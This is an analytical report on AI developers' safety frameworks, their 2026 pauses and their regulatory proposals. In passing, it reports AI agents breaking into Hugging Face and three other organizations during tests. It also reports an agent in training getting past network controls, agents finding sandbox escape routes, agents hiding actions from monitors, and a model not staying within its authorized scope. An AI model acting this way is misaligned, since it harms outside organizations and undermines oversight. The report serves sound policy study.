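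Google's clauses are looser than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google already warned that it might follow its own protocols only if other organizations adopted similar ones. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, mentions competitors in several places. When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may consider whether equally capable public models have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little danger. It may also accept a lower security level than it recommends if that level matches what others apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce such a decision or to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

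Google gives much the same reason as Anthropic, that some precautions protect society only if every relevant company takes them. For models that can fully automate AI research, it recommends level four on RAND's security scale but says the whole field must adopt it. Google does not list rivals' models as a factor when it judges whether such a model might act against its developer's wishes, which makes sense because a rival's unsafe model does not make Google's safer.

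Neither Google nor OpenAI has clearly followed Anthropic's retreat since February 2026. Google's April revision added a stricter security standard and a lower set of thresholds for less severe risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version an improvement overall, but says the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. In August, OpenAI announced that it would extend its framework to cover training as well as deployment and require stronger evidence that models behave as intended. The announcement did not mention the adjustment clause.

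The clauses show that three leading developers reached the same position, independently or by imitation, which fits the explanation. They are weaker evidence of why the developers reached it, because a company that only wanted freedom to release its products would write the same clause and give the same reason. A clause also only permits a company to lower its safeguards, and OpenAI appears never to have announced that it was using its clause.

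European law provides a partial test of this explanation. The AI Act's duties have applied since August 2025 to every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union. If the lack of a common standard were the only reason for the clauses, companies should need them less in Europe, but Google kept its clause in April 2026. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so Google may reasonably have doubted that its rivals would comply. A revision that still contained the clause after a year or two of real enforcement would be stronger evidence against the explanation.

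### What the companies stopped in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work although no American law required them to. Several of these pauses involved reinforcement learning.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The July break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI restored a restricted version fairly quickly, then cleared the work piece by piece |
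| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models intended for release | The break-in, and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The same two developments | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and its riskier RL environments | The discovery that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the RL environments; it is unclear when the evaluations resumed |
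| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | On September 20, an agent in training got past network controls and reached an outside chatbot | 11 days |
| OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Still held back in mid-November |

In its account of the August measures, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring also took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A significant number of projects involving Astra or cyberattacks stayed on hold until they met the new standard, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. The largest run resumed ten days after the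 announcement, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

The September pause followed a smaller incident, but OpenAI stopped more of its work. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on October 1, after repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

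A pilot review by outsiders earlier in the year had found more weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, reported in October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times adds that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

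These pauses contradict the strongest version of the explanation, that competition makes voluntary restraint impossible. The August measures also show that a voluntary framework can affect a company's behavior. One trigger for them was the break-in, in which Astra played no part, but the other was OpenAI's warning in early August that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold.

However, most of the pauses were short and followed an incident. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the four-month doubling rate assumed earlier, a rival that kept working through both would increase the length of tasks its models could complete by about 15%, compared with eightfold over a one-year pause. Anthropic gave up a promise that might have required a pause of years, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether a company would accept a pause that long.

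The companies also had reasons besides safety. Both were preparing to sell shares, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and an embarrassing investigation. The European Commission had just gained the power to fine them. The law therefore already mattered when OpenAI paused, even if no rule required the pauses.

Other reports from the same months suggest a lack of restraint. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed its models for catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. If the report was accurate, OpenAI weakened part of its internal oversight in the same month that its agents attacked Hugging Face.

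OpenAI's account supports a weaker version of Anthropic's explanation. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, it said the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that it could not tell whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. OpenAI had paused once but did not know whether others would. This resembles the second game described earlier, in which a trusted inspector can be as useful as a fine.

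Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, a statement that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) also reports. But Anthropic announced the delay while its chief executive was campaigning for a law on the pace of development.

### What existing law changed

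Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. This does not contradict the idea that law protects commitments, because that explanation concerns rules that hold competitors to the same safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets each developer decide how safe it has to be.

The law therefore penalizes a company for breaking a promise rather than for running a risk. In the earlier game, a company that never promised to hold back still faces no penalty for proceeding.

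METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks shows that lawmakers specified which subjects to address but left open how to address them. METR marked which text it derived from SB 53, which it derived from the European Union's code of practice, and which came directly from neither. The example methods for assessing and reducing risk are in the last group.

OpenAI has gone further by separating its legal duties from its own policy. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet the requirements of SB 53 and the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work and may go beyond the law, define catastrophic risk differently and ignore legal compute thresholds. This division lets a company experiment with stricter methods without rewriting a legal document each time. But it is also unclear which promises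 California can enforce. If a court held OpenAI only to the governance document, the company could weaken the Preparedness Framework without violating SB 53's duty to follow its published framework. The law's ban on misleading statements might still give the state a case.

The same document provides some evidence that more specific rules affect content. In April 2025 OpenAI chose to move persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. The European code, however, requires signatories to examine harmful manipulation, and OpenAI included manipulation in the framework it wrote to satisfy that code. One example from one company is weak evidence, and a company can include a risk in a document without changing any product.

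This suggests that "missing law" describes the cause too broadly. California had a law when Anthropic changed its policy, but not one that set a minimum level of safety, which Anthropic says it needs its competitors to meet.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

The American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO sends experienced staff to inspect plants, grades them and presents the results privately to the companies' chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer links its premiums to the grades, so a poor grade raises a company's premiums as well as embarrassing it.

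Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. That belief gave each company a strong interest in how the others behaved, but this was not always enough to make a company change. INPO spent years pressing Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then used its influence with the company's board, and senior executives left. Rees argues that INPO's power depended partly on the regulator, because a company that ignored INPO could expect worse from the government.

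The chemical industry tried to regulate itself without comparable backing. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental codes that members had to accept. During its first decade, the program required no independent inspection and did not publish each company's compliance record. Environmental regulators oversaw the industry but did not enforce its code.

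Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with those expected of a factory its size in the same line of business, so that a large company would not look dirty merely because it produced more. They could then check whether members improved faster than nonmembers.

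The members improved more slowly. Companies with worse records for their type of business were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the program's reputation than for its discipline. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants owned by nonmembers and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

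In both studies, companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from nonmembers in ways the researchers could not measure. The data came from the companies' own reports and covered emissions, not the likelihood of another disaster like Bhopal. Even so, the results provide little support for the hope that a shared code and peer pressure are enough. They also show a benefit of disclosure laws, since King and Lenox could find the program's weakness only because federal law required comparable emissions reports from members and nonmembers. AI developers don't publish comparable reports, because each one chooses its own tests and thresholds.

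The contrast between the two industries supports the view that self-regulation works better with a regulator behind it, but the regulator was not the only difference. INPO also had inspections, insurance penalties and universal membership. Reactor operators in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share safety information and shut down for repairs without losing the market to a rival. Frontier developers compete directly and guard their methods, so they may need outside enforcement more than the nuclear industry did and find an institute like INPO harder to run. The Hugging Face break-in may have given them some of the reactor operators' sense of a shared fate. But Three Mile Island led to a permanent institute with access to every plant, and the AI industry has nothing similar.

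### Who opposed the laws

A company has a weak claim to be the victim of a law it blocked. The best test of the explanation is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual outside audits from 2026. It would have applied to both Anthropic and its main competitors.

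**OpenAI** opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with developers that would shield them from state laws, but did not ask for binding federal safety standards to replace those laws. That August, it urged California to treat companies that followed the European code or had a suitable federal agreement as complying with state rules. Its position changed substantially in September 2026, when it called for binding rules. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that it also asked for help in slowing the race.

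OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group campaigns for a single national AI policy and against candidates who favor stricter state laws. Its targets included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The money was personal, so it does not prove what OpenAI itself wanted, but a lawmaker considering a bill would have had trouble ignoring the connection.

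**Google** also opposed SB 1047, and in its March 2025 submission to the White House it asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Google did sign the whole European code.

Meta has been the most consistent opponent. It argued against SB 1047, its lobbyists supported the moratorium, and it refused to sign the European code. In 2025 it set up its own super PACs and committed tens of millions of dollars to them to support state candidates who favored lighter regulation.

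**xAI** has a mixed record. Its owner, Elon Musk, publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, while most of the industry opposed it. The company later sued over Colorado's AI Act, which concerned discrimination, and signed only the safety chapter of the European code. A company can support rules on catastrophic risk and oppose others without contradiction, so xAI's record on frontier safety is better than the lawsuit alone suggests.

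**Anthropic** has the strongest record of supporting legislation, though its support for SB 1047 was qualified. In July 2024 it asked for changes to the bill, including less power for the state to act before any harm had occurred and no new agency for frontier models. Legislators accepted much of this. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. In 2025 Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times, and the company endorsed SB 53. On February 12, 2026, twelve days before it dropped its pause commitment, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

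Anthropic now wants the government to be able to block a release before anyone is hurt, a power similar to the one it asked California to limit two years earlier. It can reasonably say that models have become more dangerous since then. But it helped weaken a bill that would have bound its competitors, even if it never tried to defeat the bill.

Federal lobbying totals are weaker evidence than they appear. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each or which side they took. Meta's total also covers subjects such as privacy and competition.

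None of this proves that the companies caused the lack of a national law. The moratorium lost 99 to 1 despite the industry's support, so money and access did not decide that vote. Newsom gave his own reasons for his veto, and Congress might have done nothing even if every developer had asked for a law. The White House had its own objections to state regulation. The companies' influence was probably greatest in California, where a single official could stop a strong bill that the legislature had passed.

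The explanation is more convincing from Anthropic than from Google or Meta, which worked against rules that would have covered everyone. OpenAI falls in between, because it has changed its position but had opposed SB 1047. It now says it cannot tell which standards other laboratories follow. The bill would have eased that problem by requiring each of them to publish at least a redacted report from an outside auditor every year, starting in 2026.

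## What has Anthropic proposed?

In July 2025 Anthropic asked governments to make the largest AI developers disclose how they manage risk. In June 2026 it also called for compulsory testing, outside evaluation and security, and for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases. In November 2026 its chief executive outlined a proposal that would also let authorities stop training. Each proposal was stricter than the last, but only the November one ties legal requirements directly to what a model can do.

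### From disclosure to compulsory testing

Anthropic presented its 2025 proposal as an interim step. A large developer would publish a "secure development framework" explaining how it dealt with the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and of models acting against their developers' wishes. It would declare that it was following the framework and publish a system card with each release. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who exposed a lie. The proposal would not require anyone outside the company to check its tests. Frameworks would not have to cover cyberattacks, and nine months after the proposal Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

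Anthropic argued at the time that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because testing methods went out of date within months. A disclosure law would at least stop companies from withdrawing information they were publishing voluntarily, and lawmakers could use that information to decide whether to go further.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for having waited. One was the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The other was political, in that most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and modest measures felt like "all that was possible". Amodei thought the evidence from Mythos Preview had weakened both reasons.

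The two reasons lead to different judgments about the delay. Waiting did little harm if nobody could have written good rules in 2025. But if the obstacle was mainly political, a leading developer may have made stricter rules harder to pass by warning publicly against rigid standards. Amodei worried that the measures gaining support in June were at least a year behind the technology.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 would make testing compulsory. In keeping with part of the company's earlier objection, it does not list approved tests or set a passing score.

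### The duties in order

The framework would cover only developers above the compute and financial thresholds described earlier. They would have to test their models for the four dangers Anthropic identifies, including biological weapons and automated AI research.

Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would publish and follow a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and explain how the company revises it. Every year the developer would certify to a government agency that it had complied, and it could be fined for a material misrepresentation. Anthropic's list of what a framework must contain does not include capability thresholds, which California's SB 53 requires.

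Anthropic's proposal would require a developer to publish a system card for a general release only if the model was materially more capable than the developer's earlier models in one of the four areas, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The second condition is useful because a company can raise the risk by weakening safeguards, without improving its model. Limited releases would not require a card, so the proposed law would not have required one for Mythos Preview.

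At least every six months, the developer would write a **risk report** assessing the risk that remained in each area after safeguards. Readers of the public version should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with all the company's information. At the four-month doubling rate assumed earlier, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 2.8-fold in six months. Anthropic accepts that developers may have to report more often if progress accelerates.

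Anthropic's proposal would require developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or of discovering facts that gave them reason to believe one had occurred. Stolen model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which is stricter than the definition in California's SB 53. Loss of control would still count only if it caused death or injury, so OpenAI could have disputed its duty to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, much as it could under SB 53.

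Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, examine the most capable models, question the developer and publish a review. The review would have to address whether the developer had redacted too much and whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's overall risk estimate.

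**Security.** Developers would protect model weights, training systems and internal processes against outsiders and insiders, with protections "scaled to the consequences of compromise". They would describe their security program publicly in general terms and give the agency details on request. They would also regularly hire or assign people to attack their defenses, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses the attacks exposed and how far the repairs had progressed.

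| Duty | What applies to every covered developer | What rises with risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publication and yearly certification | Nothing |
| System card | A card for each general release that meets either condition | A materially more capable or less protected model requires a new card |
| Risk report | One every six months | Possibly the frequency, if progress accelerates |
| Incident report | A 15-day deadline | Nothing |
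| Outside evaluation | At least one evaluator, after six months | Possibly random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases |
| Security | A program covering the whole development environment | The strength of the protection |

Anthropic proposes fines that would grow with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, though it names no percentage. A rich company would find such fines harder to ignore than California's, which have a fixed maximum.

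Of the six duties, only security clearly has to get stronger as the danger rises. But Anthropic leaves out the specific security levels that its own Responsible Scaling Policy recommends, so a regulator enforcing the June text would have to decide what "scaled" meant for each company.

### When Congress could override the states

Anthropic proposes that federal law override state law only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, federal law would override state law only on the functions Congress expressly chose, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators or closely related reports. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor. Anthropic calls this "surgical" preemption, and says states should stay free to legislate on matters such as child safety.

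The weakness of Anthropic's condition for replacing state laws is that it compares the federal law with Anthropic's own framework, not with the strongest state law. Illinois will require incident reports within 72 hours, and California already requires large developers to send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. A federal law with a 15-day deadline and no separate report on internal use could meet Anthropic's condition and still replace both state requirements. Congress could set stricter terms, but the condition would not require it to.

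In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Baker Botts noted that the bill would override some state laws. Amodei took a position more favorable to the states in an essay on November 30. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Representative Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act in the same direction eleven days earlier. The essay and the draft bill are compatible only if risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting are among the areas where Amodei would not leave states free to go further. That would be odd, because those are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier AI.

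He said companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI regulation. But he rejected the view that liability alone would be enough.

### Resilience

The second part of the framework lists public investments that would help no matter whose model an attacker used, including models too small for the rules to cover. For biology, Anthropic recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, surveillance that can detect unfamiliar pathogens, and stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers. For cybersecurity, it recommends a reserve of hard-to-replace equipment for power and water systems, and enough government capacity to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as now, with a turnaround of less than seven days. The slow repairs after the Mythos Preview tests suggest that this capacity is badly needed.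 Anthropic admits it has far fewer ideas for resilience against loss of control and automated research.

### How much of a ladder is it?

On July 8, 2026, Anthropic recorded that the framework had met the goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap of publishing a roadmap for policymakers. Anthropic had earlier described this policy roadmap as a "regulatory ladder", a description the framework only partly fits.

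The framework details the middle step of Anthropic's original outline, which is external testing and closer oversight. It includes little about the stricter next step, and Amodei wrote in June that lawmakers should not get ahead of themselves.

Anthropic's proposal is also vague about when regulation would become stricter. Anthropic suggests that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" of enforcement and reconsider as models improve and evaluators gain experience. The yearly review would concern which developers were covered, and Anthropic does not tie any stricter duty to a test result, an incident or a date. It could, for example, have used the threshold in its own policy for significant help with known biological weapons, and proposed a law requiring an outside finding that safeguards were adequate before a company released any model above that threshold.

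A reasonable defense of the framework is that the burden on developers would rise with the danger of their models, without a new law. The government could act when a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm "even taking active safeguards into account", so a more dangerous model would need better safeguards to stay below that level of risk. The European AI Act works in much the same way. Anthropic has also written requirements for future models and found them unsuitable when the models arrived.

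But that approach relies on evaluators to notice and report each increase in danger, and the evidence from biology testing has often been ambiguous. Anthropic's framework also postpones most of the political argument over when requirements should tighten. Provisional triggers that an agency could revise would give developers notice of stricter requirements and spare officials from having to win that argument each time a model improved.

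### Models used only inside the company

The framework is also weak on models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases. Anthropic concedes much of this criticism. In the October version of its roadmap, it wrote that its existing framework "focuses on blocking or deterring the deployment of dangerous AI systems", and that policymakers might also need to control the pace of development.

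Anthropic's proposal partly covers internal models. Risk reports would have to cover any internal model "substantially riskier" than those the company offers customers, and consider internal risks "as appropriate". Security rules would protect unreleased weights, and employees could report dangers at any stage. The evaluator's access to the "most capable models" could reasonably include unreleased ones.

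However, the reporting schedule leaves a gap. Suppose a developer publishes a risk report on January 1, finishes a much stronger model on January 10 and uses it only for research. No system card is due because there is no general release, and the next risk report is not due until July 1. For 172 days, the company could use the model to design its successor without publishing anything about the model, unless a reportable incident occurred.

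It is also unclear whether the enforcement powers would cover a developer's internal use of its models. The powers concern models "as deployed" and would let the agency prohibit the "deployment" of further models. A court might read them broadly, because Anthropic uses "deployment" to include internal use elsewhere in the document. Even then, they would not cover training. If automated research is one of the four dangers, as Anthropic maintains, oversight may matter most before a model is released.

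### Pacing the frontier

On September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By September 2027, it will be possible to see whether models have acquired the abilities this forecast assumes.

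He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world, so looking for signs of dangerous behavior in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, and he believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

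His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check training as well as finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls on advanced chips.

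Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second could require legislation, or at least official permission, because competitors that agree to slow down together may face antitrust problems. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that laws take time and that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel. That is in some tension with Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause commitment, but the embedded evaluators are meant to help by letting each company see whether the others are keeping their word.

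### The five principles of November

The second essay, published on November 30, turned to legislation. Amodei called it an "early outline". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles:

1. Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
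2. A government agency or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. The authorities could stop a release, internal use or training that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
4. After a large gain in capability, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
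5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without meeting the matching standards of safety and security.

These principles largely address the criticism about internal models. The first would close the 172-day gap in the example above. The fifth is the closest Anthropic has come to proposing a law whose requirements scale with risk, though someone would still have to define the levels and the standards.

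The waiting period is the most novel idea, and some arithmetic shows how it would work. Suppose that a new model makes research *s* times as fast, and that during a wait of *w* days the company works at its old speed. The wait then delays the next model by

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

A 90-day wait would set the company back about eight days if the model speeds up research by 10%, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule would therefore hardly affect ordinary progress but would restrain runaway progress much more, and officials would not have to measure the acceleration. It would not stop progress, and developers could try to get around it by dividing one large improvement into several that are each too small to trigger a wait, or by describing capability research as safety research.

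Anthropic plans to try a 14-day delay on models that advance the frontier. During the delay, it could still use a new model for safety and security work once it judged internal use safe. If the model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be seven days. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports that the company has begun to assess risks when it trains and uses models internally.

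Along with the principles, Amodei called for tighter controls on chip sales to China. He argued that the controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to be careful. He asked Congress to pass three export bills: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). His argument answers the objection about Chinese competition only if the controls work.

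*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Thezvi, who supports much of the outline, doubts that the first two principles would change behavior. The leading laboratories already test their models, and he cannot see how to stop a reluctant company from meeting a risk-report requirement with an empty report. He points out that Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. His objection is weaker if an official can stop training when a report is inadequate, which makes the second and fifth principles much more important than the first.

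### The two proposals due by January

On October 19 Anthropic replaced its completed policy goal with two new ones. The first is to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who pays them, what they may see and how the law protects their independence. The second is to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a framework for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. Neither appears to have come out by early December, although the November essay outlines parts of both.

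Anthropic has some experience to draw on for its evaluator proposal. It announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Thezvi thinks the access laboratories have granted so far is less than employee-like, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's June framework would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer they assess, so the company will have to explain in the new proposal how a partnership of that size fits with the rule.

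The pace framework is meant to turn the fourth and fifth principles into thresholds that a regulator could apply, which is the harder task. It is due in the month when the new Congress convenes and Anthropic's postponed training run is supposed to begin.

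## What have OpenAI and other developers proposed, and whom would the proposals favour?

Anthropic's competitors also have proposals for Congress. In August 2025 OpenAI warned California against new state rules, and by September 2026 it was asking for mandatory national ones. Google wants an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision. Because both companies are large, lawmakers have reason to ask whether these proposals would make AI safer, keep smaller rivals out, or both.

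### OpenAI's letter of August 2025

OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom on August 12, 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53. In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the roughly 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety. It compared this danger to the effect of California's 1970 environmental review law, which made housing much harder to build. It added that Chinese developers would probably ignore state laws and benefit when those laws slowed their American competitors.

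OpenAI suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European code of practice. OpenAI had already signed the code and committed to working with CAISI, so it would probably have counted as compliant without changing anything.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI set out its national plan in June 2026 in a blueprint titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Under a strategy the company calls "reverse federalism", states would first pass similar laws, Congress would turn what those laws have in common into a national law, and that law would then replace the state laws on the same risks.

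OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the state laws should share three requirements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He credited California with the basic disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding verification. He argued that matching state laws can serve as a national standard until Congress acts.

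This gives Congress wording that developers already have to comply with. It is also a large change from 2025, when OpenAI treated state bills mainly as a threat. But Lehane wanted the states to have a narrow role. He warned them against "policy creep" and said they should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that OpenAI backed several California bills in September but said nothing about a proposal from Florida's attorney general that included criminal penalties and a power to suspend AI companies' operations in the state.

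A bigger difficulty is that the last step of reverse federalism, overriding state laws, prevents states from developing the rules further. If Congress had copied California's law in January 2026 and overridden all other state laws on frontier risk, Illinois could not have added its annual audits in July. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would accept a federal law that overrides state rules only on the specific subjects it covers, such as audits and transparency. He is much more wary of overriding state law on frontier risk as a whole, because Congress might never revisit the subject. OpenAI asked for the broader version, which would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

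### The seven requirements

OpenAI wants the federal law to contain at least these requirements:

- Developers would test for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for loss of control, for misalignment (a model pursuing goals in ways people did not intend), and for progress toward recursive self-improvement. They would add safeguards and explain how they manage the remaining risk.
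- They would publish a safety framework and transparency reports, but could redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.
- Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance and internal controls.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, including dangerous behavior and unauthorized access to sensitive weights.
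- They would protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders.
- Employees who reported severe risks or violations would have protection from retaliation.
- Companies that broke the rules would face enforceable consequences, and compliance would not give them blanket protection from liability.

Most of this already appears in at least one of the three state laws, which OpenAI calls a foundation to build on. The main addition is a larger role for CAISI. Once it had enough staff and expertise, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, though it could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

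OpenAI would also require periodic technical assessments of developers whose models passed certain capability thresholds. The assessors would examine security, monitoring, powerful models in internal use and progress toward recursive self-improvement. This would partly close the gap in Anthropic's June framework, under which a company could use a new model for months before its next risk report. OpenAI did not specify the thresholds or how often the assessments should happen.

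OpenAI's June proposal covered only incidents involving deployed models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The proposal might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in unless a court counted internal testing as deployment.

OpenAI's position changed after the break-in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August the company asked California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. In September it also supported a duty to notify an organization promptly in writing when a model under development or evaluation gets around the organization's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential data. The break-in would almost certainly have qualified.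 The monitoring requirement matters more, because a company has to detect an attack before it can notify anyone.

### Preemption before measurement

The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint clause by clause on June 18. It concluded that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the other requirements depend on.

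OpenAI's proposed duties to evaluate models, protect whistleblowers and preserve liability all rely on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI does not define. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress toward recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would have CAISI develop methods with help from the companies it measures. Few organizations are qualified to audit a frontier developer, so CAISI would also have to certify auditors and help fund them.

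Such details can take years to settle. The institute cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, regulators still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

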